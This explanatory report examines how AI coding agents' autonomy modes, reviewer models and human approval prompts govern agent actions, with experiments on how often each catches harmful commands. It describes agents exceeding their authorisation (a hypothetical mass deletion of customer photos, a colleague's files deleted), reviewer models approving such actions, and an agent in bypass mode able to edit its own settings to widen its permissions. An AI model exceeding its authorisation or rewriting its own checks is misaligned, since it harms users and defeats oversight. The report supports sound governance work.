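# AI agents that can run with or without human approval: how rules, audits and liability should treat the setting

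## What is an autonomy mode, and why is it hard to govern?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software, not only by producing text. For example, a chatbot can explain how to claim travel expenses, while an agent can read the receipts, open the expense system and file the claim. An autonomy mode is a setting that determines which of an agent's actions run without a person's approval. Many agent products have one. Depending on the mode, the agent may have to wait for a person to approve each important step, get clearance from a second AI model instead, or proceed without either. Users can often change the mode in the middle of a job.

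*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement over the word "agent" back to the 1970s. Companies that sell agents still define the word differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stresses that agents finish tasks independently, while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use.

An agent's parts matter more for governing modes than its definition does. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment where everything runs. The harness is the software around the model that runs its actions and enforces settings. A tool call is one action the agent requests, such as running a command, sending an email or deleting a file. The model only writes out the request. The harness checks it against its settings and, if nothing blocks it, runs the command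 and passes the result back to the model, which picks the next step. An approval is a decision to let a specific tool call run, made while the harness is still holding the request.

One model with one set of tools can work as a cautious assistant or as an unattended worker, depending on a line in a settings file. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, calls autonomy "a configurable parameter of the harness", adjustable for each task, tool or organisation. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal critique, disagrees, arguing that autonomy comes from the loop of planning and acting and is not a level or a slider. That is a fair warning to anyone who expects a stricter mode to make the model itself more careful, but a person can still set how many requests run without a person reading them. The mode can also change how the model works. According to Anthropic's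 documentation, its reviewer-model mode nudges the agent to keep going rather than stop for clarifying questions.

### Reach, reviewer and timing

Talk of an agent "on autopilot" suggests a single dial. There are at least three, and they move separately.

One is reach, meaning what the agent's actions can affect. Permissions determine what the agent's account and tools can reach, regardless of who approves its actions. If the account holds a key to the live customer database, the agent can get into that database in every mode. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and systems an action can touch. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the boundary also covers other programs the agent starts, so the agent cannot get around it by handing work to one of them. Permissions and sandboxes fail in different ways. For example, a tightly sandboxed agent that still has a network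 connection and a powerful storage key can empty the storage without touching a forbidden file on the local machine.

An autonomy mode also determines who reviews the agent's tool calls, which can be a person, a reviewer model (a second AI model that approves or blocks tool calls in place of a person), or nobody. In bypass mode, almost every tool call runs with no reviewer. Asking a person is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found some form of approval during the run in 15 production systems, which put it among the most widely deployed controls in the industry. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes separate settings for its coding agent's sandbox, when the agent must ask for approval, and who answers. A user can turn off the approval requests and keep the sandbox, or turn off both. People might describe either choice as "running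 without approval", though the possible damage is very different.

The last is timing. Review can come before or after the action, and some systems let the agent run until a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step, makes it stop and ask. Review after the action is useful only to the extent that the action can be undone. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A payment, for example, is hard to recover even if three people approved it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible. Review after the action may therefore be good enough for most of what agents do, but worthless for the few actions that can't be undone.

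Autonomy modes are also hard to govern because a setting such as "always ask first" may be enforced by code or may only be an instruction to the model. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, compared what determined whether an action went ahead in different products. In some, the application's code controlled this. In one, it depended on whether the model followed a written instruction, and in another the software sent messages by default. Users could not tell from the conversation which of these they had.

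### One deletion, three configurations

A small photo-storage company keeps its customers' pictures in a cloud file store. It also has a test database, where engineers try out changes. An engineer asks an agent to tidy the test database. Some time ago a colleague connected that database to the same file store as the live service, and the agent's account has the right to delete there. The agent finds a mass of files that match no entry in the test database, treats them as leftovers and requests a command to delete them. They are customers' photos. The command runs in each of these configurations:

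- (A) The harness showed the command to the engineer, who clicked approve.
- (B) A reviewer model checked the command, classed it as part of the clean-up and let it through.
- (C) Bypass mode was on, and the harness ran the command at once.

The model, request, account, command and loss are the same every time, and only the reviewer differs. The loss is serious. Deleting rows from a production database rates a 7 on the severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where 10 stands for irreversible harm to a whole company.

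Narrowing the agent's reach by removing its account's right to delete from the live store would have saved the photos in all three configurations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, builds on this idea by requiring approval for deletions in development and staging and refusing them in production. Such a rule would help the photo company only if the gate checked which environment the command would affect. If the gate relied on the word "test" in the engineer's request, it would apply the looser rule to the live photos.

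Configuration A also leaves open what the approver saw before approving. The same design has the harness show the approver the exact command, the reason for it and a trial run of its effects, and it ties the approval to that one command so that nobody can reuse it for another. An engineer who saw a count of the files and the name of the live store made a different decision from one who saw a line of code and a button, although the click looks identical in both cases.

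### What the user is there to do

The best-known scale of agent autonomy describes five roles for the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) introduces the scale and defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Safin and Balta adapted the scale for public offices, and the examples below are theirs.

| Role | What the user does | Example from Safin and Balta |
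|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | An official asks for the rules on a topic and the agent summarises them |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over | The agent drafts a permit assessment and the official edits it |
| Consultant | Gives direction and preferences while the agent leads | The agent outlines a review and asks which statutes come first |
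| Approver | Signs off consequential steps and clears blockages | The agent prepares a case file and waits before writing to the record |
| Observer | Watches, with an emergency stop as the only control | Compliance checks run from end to end and a supervisor reads the exceptions |

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. To show this, they describe how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at each of the five levels. As an operator, the user runs the searches while the agent suggests queries. As an observer, the user receives a finished report. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which is roughly how much an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised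 has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many powerful tools that keeps stopping to consult its user has low autonomy and high agency.

In the photo-storage case, the engineer is an approver in configuration A and at most an observer in C. Configuration B fits the scale badly because its approver, the reviewer model, is not the user. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be an AI, but they define the user as whoever made the original request, and the reviewer model did not make it.

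Safin and Balta accept the two dimensions but dispute that anyone can set them independently in practice. They argue that the more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its reach has to shrink if the results are to stay reliable. In one of their examples, an agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries to an internal page. It can run unattended because it cannot alter any official record. This seems right and is compatible with the original claim, because a designer can combine full autonomy with full reach, though doing so would usually be unwise.

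Data on actual use further complicate the idea that autonomy is a design decision. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, so many of them had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product produce autonomy together. The designer chooses the available modes and the default, but much then depends on users' habits. Feng and colleagues themselves worry about approvers who click without reading, and they point out that an agent that needs one simple approval for a risky action may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

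### Rules sit in one place and the setting in another

Most of the rules that could apply to the photo company attach to a product, a use or a company. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define an agent. It regulates AI systems, which it describes as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", a phrase that covers everything from human confirmation of every action to no confirmation at all. Under the Act, configurations A, B and C are therefore all one AI system. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's regulatory position depends on the field it works in, the kind of external action it takes and whose rights it affects. They do not list the mode, although they report that a draft European standard on risk management would have companies take the level of autonomy into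 account.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a label that depends largely on intended use, for example in education or the administration of justice. An agent that tidies a photo database would be unlikely to qualify. These duties have been delayed until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts this approach with newer laws in California and New York, which apply to large developers. It criticises both approaches because an agent's risk depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can change while the product, intended use and developer stay the same. Singapore comes closer to addressing the autonomy setting itself. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, its digital ministry (MDDI) advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy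 and its access to tools and data, and to define the points at which a person must approve its actions.

Several parties can change the setting. The provider, the company that supplies the AI system, chooses the default. Anthropic changed its own in August 2026, when a reviewer model replaced the user as the standard approver in its coding agent on several subscription plans. An administrator at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can impose managed settings that users cannot override. Where the administrator has not done so, a user can switch modes with a keystroke, and a project file stored alongside the code can set the mode for everyone who opens the project. In bad cases, the agent itself changes the setting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, always asks the user before an agent writes outside the working folders, because an agent that could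 edit its own configuration could alter its own permissions. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent started in bypass mode, which lets the agent act without review.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why this scattering is awkward for law. Regulators hold people responsible on the assumption that those people know the risks and can control them. Along an AI supply chain, the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the user knows how it is used, but nobody knows both. Modes divide the knowledge further, because the provider knows what each mode does, the administrator knows whether anyone has locked it, and only the engineer may know which mode they selected.

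### What policy, audit and liability need to know

A policymaker writes a rule before anything has happened and so cannot know which mode will be on. The rule can account for the highest reachable mode, which is the most autonomous mode a given deployment can be switched into. If any engineer at the photo company can turn on bypass mode, a rule that treats the company as running configuration A depends on engineers continuing to choose that configuration. The policymaker also needs to know who can make the switch, whether the harness enforces the limit, and how far the agent can reach after the switch. Some companies already cap the permitted level by internal policy, separately from the model's capabilities, as *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes.

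An auditor has to examine past tool calls one at a time. The settings file shows the mode on the day of the audit, which may differ from the mode when the agent ran the command on the photos. The auditor needs a record of the mode at that time, who or what set it, and who or what approved the command. Such records are technically possible. OpenAI's coding agent can log each approval or denial and whether it came from the user or from the configuration, but the export of those logs is off by default.

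Liability depends on people's choices and beliefs as well as on the record. In configuration A, a court would want to know what the engineer saw before clicking. In B, it would want to know who chose the reviewer model and what its supplier had promised about it. In C, it would ask who turned on bypass mode and whether an administrator could have blocked it. The engineer may also have wrongly believed that the agent would ask first. An operator's false belief about which mode a system is in, or what that mode does, is called mode confusion. A settings file does not record it, and the fault may lie with the engineer, with whoever changed the setting, or with a provider whose screen did not make the mode clear.

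## How do agent products set and switch modes?

The photo company's engineer could know what every mode does and still be wrong about which one is on. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the current mode depends on how the session started and what has happened since. The table lists its six modes, as described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The last column shows how each mode would handle the command that deleted the customers' photos, assuming nobody had written a special rule for it.

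| Mode | What runs without asking the user | The photo deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Waits for the engineer |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands, within the working folder | Waits for the engineer |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the reviewer model approves | Goes to the reviewer model, or to the engineer if auto mode is unavailable |
| Auto | Almost everything the reviewer model does not block | Goes to the reviewer model |
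| Don't ask | Reading, plus whatever someone approved in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Runs at once |

Accept edits mode suits people who would rather check changes afterwards in their editor. In this mode the agent can also delete files from the working folder without asking. In plan mode the agent explores and writes a proposal, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the proposal. Don't ask mode is for scripts that run with nobody present. Claude Code refuses any tool call it would otherwise ask about, so the script never hangs waiting for an answer.

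In auto mode, Claude Code checks each tool call in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation. It first looks for a written rule covering the action. If it finds none, it allows reads and edits inside the working folder, except edits to sensitive files such as its own settings. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. If the reviewer model blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer.

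The reviewer model's default block list includes mass deletion on cloud storage, which is what happened to the photos, but the model still has to identify an action as mass deletion. When Claude Code itself sends the request for review, it removes the results of earlier tool calls so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the reviewer model directly. As a result, the reviewer model may never receive the file listing that would show whose photos these are.

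Users can also set limits by typing them into the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer model will block attempts to send code to the shared repository. But the model rereads the conversation for that instruction at each check, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space. If condensing removes the message, the limit can be lost. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must stay in force.

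### Rules that apply in every mode

A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, including bypass. An ask rule forces an approval prompt even in bypass mode, but "don't ask" mode turns that prompt into a refusal. An allow rule approves an action in advance, so it makes no difference in bypass mode, where the action would run anyway.

Claude Code also has a check for some deletions, such as a command to wipe the home folder or the whole disk. In a terminal, in auto and bypass modes, it prompts the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further such commands immediately. The check would not have saved the photos, which were in a cloud store. It can also miss commands, and users of bypass mode can now turn the prompt off with the environment variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

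An ask rule no longer guarantees that a person will see the action it covers. Since 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes, tool calls that an add-on (which Anthropic calls a mod) makes itself raise no prompt, even if the user has written an ask rule for them. The same release lets mods that the agent wrote turn on without a prompt in auto and bypass modes. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply to a mod's own calls, but a mod that the user installed can approve some of the agent's calls that a deny rule would otherwise stop.

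### How a session gets its starting mode

When someone starts Claude Code in a terminal, they can set the mode with a flag, an option typed as part of the command. Without a flag, Claude Code uses the mode named in its settings files. If they don't name one, it uses the built-in default, which for interactive sessions is now auto mode.

Several settings files can specify a mode, and Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives their order of precedence. The organisation's managed settings come first, followed by any settings the user passes on the command line for one session, the user's private file for that project, the team's shared project file, and finally the user's general file for all projects.

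Suppose the photo company's engineer prefers to approve every action and has put Manual in the general file, but the team's shared project file sets the mode to accept edits. The engineer starts Claude Code in the project without a flag. Claude Code first checks the company's managed settings, which don't include a starting mode, then the command line, then the engineer's private project file, which doesn't exist. It then finds accept edits in the shared file and uses it without checking the general file. The session starts in accept edits, so the agent can delete files in the working folder without asking.

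Here is what would happen if someone changed one part of that set-up:

| Change | Starting mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer puts Manual in the private project file | Manual | That file outranks the team's shared file |
| The engineer types a flag for auto mode | Auto | A flag comes before every settings file |
| The administrator puts Manual in the managed settings | Manual | Managed settings outrank the other files |
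| The administrator disables auto mode and the engineer types a flag for it | Manual | Claude Code falls back to Manual when auto mode is unavailable |

When an administrator makes Manual the starting mode, engineers can still switch to auto mode. Disabling auto mode takes a separate setting, and so does disabling bypass mode. Only those two settings lower the highest mode engineers can reach.

Claude Code takes the mode from a single settings file but merges the permission rules (allow, ask and deny) from all of them. An engineer can therefore use a private file to override the team's mode, but not to remove the team's deny rules.

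Managed settings can fail to reach a session too. Anthropic lets administrators deliver them from its web console, through device-management software or as a file on each computer. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked of these sources and ignores the rest, even for settings the chosen source leaves blank. It doesn't warn users about the sources it skips, although a status command lists them. A company that relies on a file on each laptop could therefore lose some of its restrictions if it also starts sending a shorter policy from the console. Sessions that run on Anthropic's cloud machines never read the laptop file.

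The order above applies to terminals. The extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, has its own order and ignores project files when setting the starting mode. The desktop app saves the last mode the user picked for each folder, except plan mode. An engineer could therefore start in different modes on the same project, depending on which of the three they use.

### Why a project cannot turn on auto mode

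Project settings are shared along with the code. If a project file could select auto or bypass mode, anyone who published a project could decide how much review an agent gets on the computers of people who download it. Claude Code therefore ignores those two modes in project files but accepts the others. Project files could select bypass mode until version 2.1.257. Auto mode can run its checks on a server, and since 6 November 2026 project files can no longer turn that option back on after the user has turned it off elsewhere.

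Now that the built-in default is auto, setting auto in a project file seems to work even though Claude Code ignores the value. Suppose the engineer has chosen Manual in the general file, and a teammate changes the photo project's shared file from accept edits to auto. According to the documented order, Claude Code ignores the teammate's value and uses the built-in default without checking the general file. When that default was Manual, the session started in Manual. Now it seems to start in auto, despite the engineer's preference. The documentation still describes a session starting in Manual as a likely sign that a project file sets auto, which fits the old default better than the new one. Bypass mode doesn't have this problem, because Claude Code starts the session in Manual if a project file sets it.

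### The change of default

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records that Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and made it generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic justified this with tests in which the reviewer model blocked more dangerous commands than people did. Manual remained the default at first for Enterprise customers and those using the models through the API or cloud providers such as Amazon, to give administrators time to review the change. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps on the same three plans.

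By late November, auto mode was the built-in default in Claude Code 2.1.283 and later for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. The exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health data privacy law. Their sessions start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, but auto and bypass modes remain available.

People who had already chosen another starting mode kept it, and Claude Code showed many of them a one-time prompt offering to switch. Everyone else sees a notice the first time the new default starts a session in auto mode. An engineer who had never changed the setting could go from approving most commands to approving very few after a software update and a one-line notice. Two engineers with identical settings can start in different modes if only one has updated.

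Scripts that run Claude Code without a user present start in Manual mode, where any tool call that needs approval fails unless someone has arranged for approval in advance. Before version 2.1.302, though, some of these scripts could start in auto mode if the user had turned off telemetry, the usage data that the program sends to Anthropic, so a privacy choice could change who reviewed the agent's actions.

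### What can change the mode during a session

Once a Claude Code session is running, any of these can change who approves the agent's actions:

- The user presses Shift+Tab, which moves to the next mode in a cycle. Switching to auto mode this way needs no confirmation. If bypass mode is available, it comes before auto mode in the cycle, so a user heading for auto mode passes through it.
- The user answers a prompt about a command with "Yes, and switch to auto mode". This approves the command and also hands most later decisions to the reviewer model.
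- The user approves a plan. One option carries out the plan in auto mode and another keeps manual approval of each edit. If the session started with bypass mode enabled, the first option switches to bypass instead.
- The reviewer model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total. Auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again, but approving the prompted action resumes auto mode.
- An administrator disables auto mode. Running sessions leave it when the new setting reaches them, whereas older versions let them continue until they ended.
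- Anthropic turns auto mode off from its own servers. A session that receives this answer cannot use auto mode again, so the user has to start a new one after Anthropic restores it.

While the agent is still planning, pressing Shift+Tab leaves plan mode without approving anything. Once the finished plan is on the screen with its approval prompt, the same shortcut approves the plan, and the agent starts editing. A user who means to back out can therefore approve the plan by mistake.

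Bypass mode is harder to enter by accident, because a user can switch to it only in a session that started with it available. But one of the starting flags makes it available without turning it on, so a session can show Manual on the screen and still be a few keypresses from running everything without review.

The agent has fewer ways to change the mode. Asking it in the chat to switch does nothing, and the reviewer model's default rules forbid the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window. But in bypass mode, the agent can edit Claude Code's settings files without a permission prompt. Claude Code rereads those files while it runs, so a new allow rule can take effect mid-session while the mode shown on the screen stays the same.

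### Codex separates the boundary from the approval

In Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI keeps the sandbox separate from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists common combinations, which worked as follows in May 2026:

| Sandbox | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | The agent reads freely and asks before editing, running commands or using the network |
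| Read-only | Never | The agent can only read |
| Workspace | Untrusted | The agent edits project files and asks before running commands outside a trusted set |
| Workspace | On request | The agent edits and runs commands in the project, and asks before editing outside it or using the network |
| Full access | Never | Everything runs, with no sandbox and no questions |

The safest row and the most dangerous row both contain "Never", so a blanket ban on agents running without approval would forbid both.

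By default, the user answers Codex's approval requests, but they can hand this job to a reviewer model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and the model reviews only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, not actions the agent can already take inside the sandbox.

That makes the boundary very important. Suppose the photo company's engineer uses Codex with the workspace sandbox, the on-request policy and the reviewer model. The network is off by default, so the command to delete photos from the cloud store needs approval and goes to the reviewer model. If the engineer has already turned on network access for the project, the same command can run inside the sandbox without review by a person or a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer model would normally check a shell command like this one even without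 a sandbox.

OpenAI's description is right about the agent's reach, but replacing the user with a reviewer model also changes who makes the final decision. When the user is the reviewer, their approval doesn't face a second check. If the reviewer model refuses an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the model reviews the retry and can still refuse it after taking the user's approval into account.

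The two companies also differ in what the reviewer model can read and how their products respond to repeated refusals. OpenAI's reviewer model can read relevant results from earlier tool calls, which gives it a better chance of detecting that the photos are live but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which lets the work continue only if the user is there to answer.

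### Names that mislead

Mode names are a poor guide to what the modes do, even within one product. In Claude Code's settings files, the value for Manual mode is "default", left over from when Manual was the default. An administrator who writes "default" today still gets Manual, although leaving the setting out gives auto. In Codex, the standard preset is called "Auto", but a person still approves requests to leave the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves them.

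Plan mode can mislead more seriously, because the screen shows "plan mode on" whether or not Claude Code is blocking edits. In an interactive terminal session where bypass mode is available, Claude Code still instructs the agent to plan without editing, but if the agent tries to edit anyway, the edit runs without a prompt.

Labels can also differ between devices. Someone can use a phone to follow a session running on their own computer. The computer never reports bypass mode to the phone app, so the label on the phone does not change when a person at the computer switches to bypass.

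Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud services, has a Review mode that requires a person's approval for infrastructure operations but, by design, not for emails. A manager could wrongly assume from the name that the agent does nothing without approval. A contract that requires "Review mode" would leave the same gap unless it listed the actions that need approval.

### Rules for each tool

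GitLab, a platform where teams store and build software, avoids part of this problem by giving each tool its own setting. Its *Agent tool governance* feature, in beta in June 2026, lets an administrator choose from three settings. Always Allow runs the tool without a prompt, Always Ask shows the user a card describing the action, and Always Deny hides the tool from the agent. By default, tools that only read run freely, while tools that write or delete need approval.

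In GitLab, the owner of a group of projects sets the rules for the group, and people who run an individual project can make a rule stricter but not looser. In Claude Code, by contrast, the photo company's engineer could use a private file to replace the team's choice of mode with a more permissive one. If a persistent error prevents GitLab's software from determining which rules apply, the agent gets no tools.

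GitLab's documentation is less clear about tools that nobody has configured. It says they fall back to the default settings, which would require approval before a deletion, but it also says that a tool without any rule defaults to Always Allow. An administrator who wants to approve deletions would be safer setting a rule for those tools explicitly.

Rules of this kind work best when each tool does one thing. A tool that deletes a project is easy to classify, but a tool that runs any command the agent writes can read, write or delete depending on the command. Permission to run Python, a programming language, is close to permission to do anything. OpenAI advises against such broad rules in Codex because they can remove the boundary at which its reviewer model checks the agent's actions. Claude Code suspends them in auto mode, so that its reviewer model checks the commands, and restores them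 when the user leaves that mode. If an engineer with such a rule switches from auto to Manual expecting closer supervision, the agent's Python scripts may then run without review.

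## Does human approval catch harmful actions?

Manual mode depends on people refusing dangerous commands when they see them. In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment comparing people with its reviewer model. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, although nothing dangerous ran if they did.

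The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer model blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the model allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

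Human approval added very little to the model's review in this experiment. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. The testers also did worst on the commands that the model allowed, where a second check mattered most. They refused only 5% of these, compared with about 15% of the commands that the model blocked, although the 5% figure is based on just six refusals.

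Even that small gain depends on giving both reviewers a veto. If the model only flagged commands and someone who behaved like these testers made the decision, only the 137 commands that both refused (13.0%) would stay blocked. This assumes that people would take no more care over a flagged command, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests they may not. In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. For one group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. Participants approved 46% of those 7, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on all 18 actions themselves.

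An organisation that wants both human and model review should therefore let either reviewer stop an action, rather than ask a person to confirm or dismiss the model's blocks. Claude Code's fallback returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row, so it relies on people just when the model is blocking most often.

### Approval fatigue

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer model's rate stayed flat. Researchers call such a decline approval fatigue, meaning that people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

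Developers describe approving requests out of habit. One quoted in *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". If repeated prompts use up reviewers' attention, adding more can make an agent more dangerous, because questions about harmless actions leave less attention for harmful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this result in a mathematical model of reviewers who tire, but does not test it with people.

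Many users avoid the prompts, so their realistic alternative to a reviewer model is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, nearly half of active terminal users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, often one broad enough to cover any Python script. OpenAI noticed the same kind of rule among its own staff.

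### Would a careful person do better?

Anthropic commissioned the experiment, sells the product and published the result to justify a change of default. It does not say who chose the dangerous commands or how many different ones there were, so they may have been easier for the reviewer model to catch than those that occur in practice. It also does not report how often the model or the testers refused safe commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

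The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on a live system. They were not protecting their own code or their employer's customers, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. An engineer at the photo company would also know things about the systems that a hired tester could not.

Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, yet those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Several differences could explain why they did better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Participants made only 18 decisions, and they should have refused more than a third of the actions. In Anthropic's experiment, a single bad command could come after dozens of routine ones. That is closer to ordinary work with a coding agent, but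 it suggests that the 13.6% result depends as much on the kind of prompt as on the people responding to it.

Anthropic distinguishes habitual from careful approval. In March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the reviewer model had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Some of those actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch some of these actions. Anthropic warned there that auto mode did not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised users to review changes to such systems themselves. Nobody has yet run the August experiment on engineers responsible for the systems at risk.

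### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. This does not prove that they are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. OpenAI's reviewer model approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Judging a reviewer requires knowing how many of the harmful requests it refused, which an approval rate does not measure.

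Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

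These percentages don't show which mode is safer overall, because they leave out how often the safety system flags sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto sessions, the reported rates would mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 auto ones, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own modes, and those who follow Anthropic's advice use manual mode for their most dangerous work, where mistakes can do more harm. The field data are consistent with the experiment but add little independent support.

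Some people who stop approving actions may still supervise the agent in another way. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that experienced users both auto-approve and interrupt more often, which it interpreted as a sign of active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Many of these interruptions steer the work rather than prevent damage. People who monitor an agent can also miss errors, as they did when reading lists of an agent's steps in the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). And an engineer watching the screen may notice the photo deletion too late.

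People were also less involved in complex tasks. Across Anthropic's wider customer base, they were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would have gone to a person in manual approval mode. Instead, a reviewer model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

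The sample does not show whether people would have caught more or less. To assess safety, Trębacz and colleagues relied on artificial cases, in which the model denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's intentions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. They did not test people on the same cases. They also warn that the system does not guarantee security.

### Ambiguous requests

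Reviewer models do much worse when the user has not made clear what the agent may touch. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, run in spring 2026. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open the exact targets, how much damage was possible or the level of risk. They then used an answer key to judge 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure of 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks, not to an error in that figure.

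*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of three products. The reviewer models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly higher rate than legitimate ones.

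The main problem was missing information. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in its tools' output. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without mentioning that it could delete only the user's own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer model approved. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the permitted scope to each request, the reviewer models approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Real users would probably benefit less, because the researchers took these statements from the answer key.

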